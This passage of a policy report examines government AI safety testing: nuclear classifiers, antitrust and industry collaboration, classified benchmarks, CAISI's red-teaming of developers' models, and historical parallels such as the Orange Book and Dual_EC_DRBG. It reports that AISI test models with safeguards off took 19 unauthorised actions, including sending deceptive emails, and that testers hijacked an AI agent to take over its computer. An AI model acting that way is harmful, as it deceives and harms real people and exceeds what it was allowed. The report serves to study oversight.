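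The Frontier Model Forum's public material contains no evidence that any other developer has adopted the classifier or its indicators. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months after the offer, mentions classifiers only as one safeguard that developers could use. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists the Axios story about Anthropic's announcement but reports no adoption. Other developers could still be using the classifier or its indicators, since the forum publishes material on nuclear threats only after careful review, and a company might prefer not to tell would-be weapon builders what it looks for.

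It is also unclear how much Anthropic offered. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool, and Anthropic's post refers to making "these resources" available. But sharing an approach provides less than sharing a finished classifier, and the word "blueprint" suggests that each company would have to make its own arrangement with the NNSA. A rival would then need time from the agency and from its own engineers, and would have to check that the classifier worked on its own users' conversations. Sharing a description of the method through the forum is useful, but rivals would still have to do most of this work.

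### Whether knowledge is the main barrier

The forum's 2026 update contains a serious objection to the whole idea. In 2025 the forum and a research centre in Vienna held workshops with nuclear security experts, who thought the main obstacle to acquiring a nuclear device was getting high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. The update concludes that it may be better to concentrate on strengthening the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do.

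This objection has some historical support. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. If a student could do that without AI, a chatbot that explains the same physics may not add much danger.

But the workshops excluded weapons design because the participants couldn't assess it without classified information. They covered sabotage and theft from civilian nuclear sites, so they didn't examine the risk that the NNSA's indicators address. The government also thought Phillips's design dangerous enough to classify. And knowledge still matters even if material is important, particularly for a state that already has the material and lacks experienced designers. The objection is a good reason not to treat the classifier as a major defence against nuclear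 terrorism, but a weaker reason not to run it, since a developer that already has such a classifier can probably keep it going fairly cheaply.

Outsiders also have to trust the indicators without checking them, because only the NNSA and Anthropic know what they are, and both have an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. Publishing the indicators would let other researchers check them but would also show people how to evade the classifier. A reasonable compromise would be for a third party with security clearance, such as a national laboratory that hadn't worked on the project, to test the classifier with new prompts and publish the exact counts.

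### Antitrust law and shared safety tools

Developers that share a tool through an industry body are cooperating with competitors, and agreements between competitors can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law. According to an article in Lawfare, the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If Anthropic gives its classifier to rivals and each decides for itself whether to use it, the arrangement seems unlikely to harm customers. If five developers agree not to release any model that fails a shared test, they might prevent a disaster, but they would also be competitors agreeing to hold back a product.

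Companies have had less official guidance on when they can legally collaborate with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on the subject. The agencies were consulting on it in 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, sent them comments in May.

Under a 1984 law, companies that register a joint research venture with the Justice Department no longer risk triple damages in private antitrust suits. American companies formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994, according to Mowery's article. Registration might suit a few AI developers that wanted to build a tool together, though they could still be sued.

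Such suits are a real possibility. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

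The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it wouldn't directly threaten a shared nuclear classifier, which doesn't delay any company's model. A joint promise to obey a release test would be much closer to what the plaintiffs complain about. The companies' leaders disagree about how much legal protection they need. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

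Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed an exemption in July, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would let companies exchange information or assistance in good faith to deal with listed AI security risks, including the risk that a model substantially helps somebody develop a nuclear weapon. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so giving a rival the nuclear classifier would appear to qualify. Companies could also coordinate a delay to a release if they first notified the attorney general in writing.

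The protection has limits. A company that receives help must have controls to stop its staff from using that help for other purposes. The exemption for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts. It is also an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. A cautious company might still hesitate, though it would have a much better defence than it has now.

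Gold reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). On 23 July, members of both chambers also introduced a separate bill for such an exemption, and the House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Its sponsors say that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards, and that companies already have this kind of protection when they share cyber threat information (Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Schnabel and Crane likewise argue that the bill would help keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate joint work on AI security (*Antitrust Uncertainty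 and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much sharing the law prevents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Senator Banks's office (2026)), which could mean that some companies keep quiet for commercial reasons and blame the law. Antitrust worries didn't stop Anthropic from offering to share its work on the classifier, eight months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines.

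An agency can also avoid much of the problem by dealing with each developer separately. The NNSA could give the same indicators to Google and OpenAI, and neither would need an agreement with Anthropic. This would take the agency more time than a single transfer through the forum, but its experts could check that each company's classifier worked.

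## Tests that cannot be published

The NNSA could give Anthropic its nuclear indicators without revealing how weapons work, but agencies can't rewrite every test that way. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a tester needs questions about the hardest steps and an answer key, and anyone who stole the key would have the instructions. A hacking test is hardest to cheat on if it uses software flaws that nobody has announced, but publishing it would point criminals to those flaws.

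Publication can also spoil a test whose contents are harmless, because developers may train their models on it or build defences against the particular attacks it contains. NIST has noted that models increasingly resist known, fixed attacks, which makes it harder to measure what a determined attacker could do. CAISI has worked with Gray Swan, an AI security company, on a competition to find attacks that succeed, and it plans to use the competitors' strategies to improve its own tests.

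An agency that keeps a test secret can still run it on a developer's model and report the results. The report's usefulness depends largely on its detail. Engineers can learn little about what to change from a single score, but if the report describes one successful attack and the steps to repeat it, they may be able to fix the weakness within days, even if they never see the rest of the test.

The US government has three versions of this service:

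| Service | What the developer provides | What it gets back | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | A model | Its scores and how they compare with other models' | The method and a leaderboard |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Access to major new models before and after release | Findings about its own models | Whatever CAISI may publish |
| The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Early access to a model, if it agrees | An assessment, if officials think it appropriate | Neither the benchmark nor the rules for early access |

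### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched this programme in July 2026 to test models on unpublished data. The evaluation plan, NIST (2026), describes two ways to take part. A data provider, such as a hospital with unreleased scans, submits data and a task for models to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model developer submits a model and learns the model's score on each dataset and how it compares with other models.

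NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. This matters because a tester who uses a model over the internet has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could save it for training. NIST plans to keep only the data secret and to publish a leaderboard that names each model, dataset, task and scoring method, and gives the uncertainty in each score.

The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's announcement. None of them tests whether a model is dangerous, including the public safety task, where public safety is only the subject of the images.

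The programme started with those three tests and results from one model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and to sensitive but unclassified government data, though it has set no dates. The programme could eventually run the power-grid test if the test's data fell into that category, but it could not run a nuclear weapons test.

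Even held-back data can lose some of their value if developers submit many versions of a model. Suppose a developer submits ten versions to a 100-question test, and each version would get half of all similar questions right. Chance typically moves a score by about 5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58 percent on average. The developer could advertise that score without improving the model or seeing the questions. NIST could prevent this by limiting submissions and replacing the questions regularly.

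### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements are closer to a safety service. Under the early ones, Anthropic and OpenAI would give NIST "access to major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't require anyone to tell the public about the tests, and they left out other leading developers. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

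OpenAI has described one case in which this testing led to a fix. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had thought its other protections would make such flaws useless to an attacker. But the testers combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI model, and could then take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

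OpenAI didn't need a copy of CAISI's tools to do this, because the testers could tell it exactly what was wrong. The case shows that the service can work, but not how often it does, because a developer has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed quickly than one it left alone.

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put a new executive order into effect, the Wall Street Journal reported. The story, which Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The sources said officials were increasingly worried about models helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. One model that concerned them was Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. CAISI would probably keep testing models and working with other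 agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" while the NSA did the classified work. He argued that published results help other researchers build better tests, and said CAISI had already warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

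The pause wasn't complete, as CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites this assessment but complains that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models, and asks why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements. By then CAISI had lost two directors in four months, one after four days in the job.

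A developer with an agreement loses little from such a pause, since officials can still report findings to it privately. The pause does more harm to smaller developers that might have the same weakness, and to customers choosing between models.

### Executive Order 14409

The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced hacking and similar work. They must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own result (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation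 and Security* (2026)).

The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

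The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Some news reports wrongly described the period as a review before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump refused to sign it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases" (Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*).

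Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they went through it with a group of companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials didn't plan to publish it.

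People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems.

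The framework leaves out open-weight models. The government can test those after release without anyone's permission, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3, but by then nobody can withdraw them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the framework therefore excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But a company outside the framework faces fewer hurdles.

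A company that wasn't at the meeting would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, as Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

### The refusal to release the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were involved and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

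On 30 October, the government refused to hand over the main documents, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, with 60 pages between them, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

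- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, and the confidentiality of its own deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority. The government again cited internal deliberations and legal advice.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The government said it had chosen the partners from confidential customer lists.

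Even without the documents, the list shows that the messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model that month. There is no public evidence of whether any developer changed a model because of the classified benchmark.

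### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also prevents developers from adjusting a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA also knows a great deal about attacks that it couldn't use in a public test. Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, called the classified benchmark and the process for identifying covered models important steps towards managing the risks systematically.

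But developers can't check a score if they can't inspect the test. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it solves 60 percent of them. A new model is marked as solving 31, or 62 percent, so it is covered. If the graders wrongly marked two failures as successes, the correct score would be 58 percent and the model would not be covered. The developer's engineers might find both mistakes in an afternoon if they had the logs, but without them the developer has no way to know that anything went wrong.

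Mistakes in the other direction are worse for everyone else. If a broken tool makes the model fail tasks it could have solved, the benchmark would make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer would have little reason to complain. Public tests have such faults too, but many users are looking for them.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can turn down the programme but not the label, which depends on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His objection is strong for released models, which the NSA can test like any other user, but weaker for unreleased ones, because the agency normally needs the developer to provide access.

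The label carries no penalty, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected once most companies join. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer could reasonably worry that refusing might have consequences.

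Handing over a model also has risks. Officials may ask searching questions about how the company trained it, and a government system that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for spies. The tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, AISI gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to test their hacking abilities. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

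Outsiders have the least information. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. The comparison is only partly fair, because publishing an AI security test could help someone cause the harm it tests for, which isn't true of a crash test.

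The case for publishing the framework is stronger than the case for publishing the benchmark. Knowing how long a review lasts, how a company's secrets are protected and how partners are chosen would not help anyone pass the benchmark or break into a computer. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It may contain some sensitive details, such as the threshold, but officials could remove those. The government told Protect Democracy that it couldn't reasonably separate out any part of the records for release. That claim is hard to assess from outside, though it would be surprising if all seven pages were equally sensitive.

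### The red-teaming report that NIST never published

Results can also stay unpublished even when the test isn't secret. In September and October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran a red-teaming exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three language models online. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong and a television guide reveal spoilers.

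The organisers then picked some of the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a security conference in late October. Four companies submitted products, including one that turned text into video. Two teams tried to make the products misbehave across six categories of risk. They also judged how useful NIST's own guide to generative AI risks was for planning such attacks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes both exercises but doesn't report how many attacks succeeded.

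WIRED later obtained the findings. The participants had found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data, and that some of the risk categories in NIST's guide were too poorly defined to be useful. Both findings could have helped developers who weren't there, because many of them used the same guide.

One participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the teams had written a report on their attacks, which was never published. The post gives the date as January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment (The Decoder's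 *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

The timing fits this explanation, but the explanation rests on unnamed sources. The former employee's remark also suggests that the change of president wasn't the only obstacle. The danger of the test is unlikely to have been the reason, since the targets were commercial office products and the organisers had recruited the public. The four companies may have learned about their own weaknesses, but other developers couldn't learn from the results. In July 2025, the administration's own AI plan called for the same kind of red-teaming.

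NIST could have reduced this risk by settling the publication terms before the exercise. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A similar rule would have given the four companies time to act, and officials could not have stopped the report without breaking the agreement.

### Designs between open and secret

An agency can publish a test's method and keep its questions private, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation. For a cyber benchmark, it could publish the number of tasks, the kinds of skill they measure and the scoring method. It could also release old tasks once software makers have fixed the flaws those tasks involve. Developers could then check the retired tasks for broken tools and grading mistakes, which would give them some idea of how reliable the current tasks are.

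Another option is to test with harmless stand-ins. Anybody can see and repeat a test of whether a television guide reveals spoilers, because a leaked spoiler hurts nobody. But developers presumably work much harder to block weapons advice than spoilers, so a model could do badly on the harmless test and well on the dangerous one. Stand-ins are therefore more useful for comparing attack methods than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

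Officials can also write summaries at a lower classification, as the NNSA did with its nuclear indicators. The NSA could tell a developer which kinds of hacking tasks its model solved and how much help the model needed, without describing the tasks. It could tell the public how many models it had tested and how many were covered. The order allows agencies to share assessments but doesn't require it, so developers depend on officials choosing to share them.

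Security clearances would let some of a company's employees inspect the test and check the grading. However, a cleared engineer might learn exactly why a model failed and be forbidden to tell the colleagues who could fix it, so clearances are more useful for confirming that a score is right than for acting on it. They also take a long time to get, and the United States normally gives them only to citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers.

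Independent evaluators could do some of the checking instead. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman noted that the order gives such evaluators no apparent role in the benchmark, and proposed standards for giving qualified outsiders access to models. He also warned that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies allow them. As with the nuclear classifier, an outsider with clearance could rerun a sample of the secret tasks and publish whether the scores matched. This would be a fairly cheap way to reassure both developers and the public.

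In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026 would create a shared set of testbeds (places with the computers, data and staff to run tests). The Department of Energy and NIST would run the programme, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and experts. Developers could submit models voluntarily. Testing would focus on security weaknesses, including hacking abilities and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and would use classified testbeds where necessary. The programme would also have to make its tests as automated and reproducible as practicable, and try to design versions that need less computing power.

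This would put secret and unclassified tests in one programme, so a developer might get detailed results from the unclassified tests and a summary of the secret ones. The national laboratories also have the weapons knowledge that NIST lacks. Trahan has argued separately that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

But the draft would keep much of the programme's work private. A company could mark the information it contributed as confidential, and then only the company and the programme's staff could see it. Officials could publish combined results that didn't identify anyone. These terms would make companies more willing to take part, but customers might learn that two of nine models had failed a test without learning which two.

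The draft is also slow by the standards of AI. It would give the agencies a year to set up the programme and another three to report on whether it was working. The funding would be a bigger change. The draft would separately authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, for three years, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

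## Why a developer takes up a government tool or leaves it

A developer may not use a government tool even if an agency has settled the rights to it, published the code and paid for its upkeep. The developer compares the tool's expected costs with its expected benefits, and many of the benefits depend on what customers, regulators and rival developers do.

### The developer's costs and gains

Free software still takes work to install. Engineers have to connect it to the company's models and computers, check that it doesn't expose secrets, and redo part of this whenever the tool or the company's systems change. Even Apollo Research expected that moving its tests to Inspect might take weeks. Once the tool is installed, people have to run the tests and read the logs, and other teams usually want the engineers who can do this well.

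A tool that delays a model's launch can be very expensive for the developer. Suppose a new model will earn $5 million a day (an invented figure). A test that holds up the launch for four days costs the developer $20 million, but the same test causes no delay if it runs alongside other checks that take at least as long. An agency can therefore make a tool much more attractive by making it fast and able to work on unfinished models.

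A test can also create legal trouble. If it shows that a model gives useful advice on making poisons, and the company releases the model anyway, the test record could later help somebody prove in court that the company knew about the danger. A company that never ran the test can say it didn't know, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against testing. But once most developers run a test, a court may consider a developer careless for skipping it.

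The gains differ in how much they depend on other developers:

| Gain | Does it depend on others using the same tool? |
|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | No. A fault is worth fixing before launch whatever rivals do. |
| Less engineering work | Partly. More users find more faults and can share the upkeep. |
| Compliance with laws and contracts | Sometimes. Regulators may treat common practice as the standard. |
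| Customers' trust | Largely. A score means little to a buyer who can't compare it with others. |
| Comparable results | Entirely. |

Because of the last two, developers may all wait for one another. Suppose again that a test costs a developer $3 million a year and saves it $1 million. Suppose also that buyers ignore safety scores until three of the five leading developers publish them, after which each publisher earns an extra $2.5 million a year. If three publish, each gains $500,000 a year, not counting any benefit to outsiders. But a company that publishes alone loses $2 million a year, so all five may skip the test. A large customer or a regulator could end the wait by asking all five for scores at once.

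### The Orange Book

The US government tried to create this kind of demand for secure computers in the 1980s. Defence agencies wanted machines that people with different security clearances could share without secrets leaking between them, and had funded several attempts to build them. In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to set security criteria for commercial products instead, and a centre at the NSA published the criteria in 1983 in what became known as the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the scheme worked and why companies gained so little from it.

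A company submitted its product, and a team of government evaluators assigned it a class. From lowest to highest, the classes were D (minimal protection), C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. At C2, users could control who read their files, and the system recorded what people did. From B1 upwards, the system also had to label secret information and stop programs from copying it into files that people without clearance could read. The centre expected companies to pass C2 quickly, treat B1 as practice, and then build the B2 to A1 systems it wanted most.

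Companies found the evaluations hard to predict. An early draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a likely C2, but the evaluators gave it C1 in 1984, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much, though a competing product had it and passed.

The final version of the Orange Book contained no examples of suitable products, so evaluators and companies argued about what its terms covered. An entry in their online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also wanted detailed design documents, even for C2, one of the lower ratings. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers didn't need.

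Few customers wanted the most secure products. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a consulting firm rather than keep marketing it. Commercial buyers had no use for secrecy labels. Even the military struggled with them, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an email system that enforced the labeling rules was almost unusable.

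The government then lowered its aim with a 1987 policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from 4 in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Evaluators completed 76 between 1984 and 1998, counting repeat evaluations of the same product, but only 15 were at B2 or above. So the purchasing rule seems to have worked for features that companies could add to their standard products, but not for the expensive redesigns the centre had hoped for.

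Other countries set up their own schemes, and companies that sold abroad had to go through two evaluations. The international Common Criteria eventually replaced these schemes. By then, people who looked for security flaws had shown that evaluated products were no more resistant to attack than others. In 2014 the American successor to the Orange Book scheme stopped evaluating whole operating systems, because the security benefit didn't justify the cost.

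Lipner thinks the harm probably outweighed the good. The government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, and neither it nor anyone else valued the changes the Orange Book required. He credits the scheme with making companies more aware of security. C2 features are common today, but he leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. He isn't neutral, since he worked on the early military research, reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's programme for writing more secure software. But the evaluation counts and the cancelled products support his view.

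Testing a finished AI model costs a developer much less than redesigning an operating system, so a fairly small amount of demand might be enough to persuade developers to do it. But the effort would still be wasted if models that passed turned out to be no safer than untested ones.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST did much better with encryption. The government's standard method for scrambling data, DES, dated from 1977, and faster computers were making it easier to break. In 1997 NIST announced an international competition to replace it. Cryptographers submitted 15 designs, and experts around the world looked for weaknesses in them. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, and in 2001 it published that design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which anyone could use without paying royalties.

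Federal agencies had to protect confidential data with either AES or TDES, a strengthened version of the old method. A company that wanted to sell them encryption also needed a certificate from NIST's testing programme. Certification typically cost $50,000 to $100,000, including staff time and fees, according to *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018). The programme's laboratories tested only the part of a product that did the encryption. Microsoft, for example, had to submit only the encryption library in Windows, whereas an Orange Book evaluator would have examined the whole operating system.

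Most private companies could choose whether to use AES, and they had good reasons to do so. It ran about six times as fast as TDES. It also became more useful as more people adopted it, because two organisations can exchange encrypted data only if both support the same method. Leech and colleagues write that AES met little resistance in Europe because the open competition was global and the winners were European.

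NIST paid for the study, and NIST announced its main result as a minimum benefit of $250 billion. Leech and colleagues reached it in four steps:

1. They asked makers and users of encryption what they would have spent or lost without AES. They assumed that several methods would have split the market until about 2005, although they counted the cost of only one extra method.
2. Of the 169 organisations and individuals that responded, 74 gave enough figures to calculate a benefit. A statistical model estimated the benefits of the other 95 from their industry and type of work.
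3. They added interest at 7 percent a year, which brought the total for all 169 to about $8.9 billion in 2017.
4. They scaled up the totals for seven sectors according to employment. The 13 health care respondents employed about 90,000 of that sector's 20.2 million workers, so their $555 million became $124 billion.

The last step is the weakest, because about half of the $250 billion comes from those 13 health care respondents, and an organisation that answers a long survey about encryption probably cares more about it than the average clinic does. Leech and colleagues call the total a lower bound because they left out some industries and many benefits that respondents couldn't quantify, but the scaling could easily have inflated the total by more than these omissions reduced it.

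The figures from the 74 respondents alone give a benefit of about $29 for every dollar NIST spent. This estimate is safer, but it still relies on guesses about a world without AES. NIST spent only about $2.6 million a year on the programme, so the benefit could be much smaller than the study suggests and still justify the cost.

Even AES took years to spread. Other standards bodies produced few standards that relied on it before 2005, partly because a new standard usually takes two to five years to write. An AI test could be obsolete before a standard that relied on it was finished. The closest AI equivalent to AES would be something that changes slowly, such as a common format for recording test results.

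### Dual_EC_DRBG

Another NIST standard seriously damaged the agency's reputation. Encryption needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The standard, which NIST adopted in 2006, contained four methods for generating these numbers. The NSA had supplied two of the methods, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG.

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Someone who chooses both points can secretly keep a number that links them and use it to predict the generator's output. Someone can also choose the points in a way that proves nobody has such a number. NIST's standard described how to do this, but it seems nobody ever did, according to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a presentation by NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015).

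In 2007, two outside researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference that the generator could contain a back door, but they didn't accuse anyone of putting one there. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had put one there. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST said it would not deliberately weaken a standard, told people to stop using the generator, and withdrew it in April 2014.

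Few companies had relied on Dual_EC_DRBG, the NIST random number generator suspected of having an NSA back door. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that 66 of the 401 products and modules on NIST's list included the generator, and only six of those offered no alternative. The generator was about a thousand times slower than the other methods, so most developers had little reason to use it even if they trusted the NSA.

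Kelsey blames several failings at NIST. Its staff relied on the NSA for expertise they lacked, and the people editing the standard ignored or played down outside criticism and kept poor records. NIST had sometimes listed NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, so readers couldn't easily tell that the NSA was involved.

An advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and said NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted" (NIST, 2014). NIST promised to name NSA contributors and to answer all public comments openly. Kelsey thought such changes were mostly not enough without more independent expertise and a different culture.

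Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* says the affair damaged NIST's standing among cryptographers. Many people already believed in 1976 that the NSA had put a back door in DES, according to Route Fifty's *NSA's reported tampering could change how crypto standards are made* (2013). But companies don't seem to have abandoned AES. Leech and colleagues calculated that its yearly benefit to their 74 respondents rose from about $200 million in 2013 to $399 million in 2017. These figures rest partly on estimated growth rates, but they suggest that a standard can keep its users after a scandal if outsiders have examined it thoroughly and it works well.

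The design of Dual_EC_DRBG was public, but publishing an AI tool's code may likewise not be enough if nobody can check where part of it came from. An AI test might include a grading model or a prebuilt software package from an intelligence agency. A developer would be sensible to rebuild the package from its source code, use its own grading model, and run the test on a computer with no internet connection. It can do all this with Inspect, but not with the NSA's classified hacking benchmark.

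### What laws and purchasing rules require

Demand for AI testing now comes from the European Union, several American states and federal agencies that buy AI. Very little of it is demand for a particular tool:

| Source of demand | What it requires | Tool, method or outcome | Legal benefit of using a government tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Rigorous evaluations and usually outside evaluators | Method | Slight, if the tool is public |
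| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | The developer describes its own methods | No direct protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | The developer describes its own methods | None apparent |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Method | None apparent |
| Federal purchasing rules | Testing of some AI systems before agencies use them | Method | None apparent |

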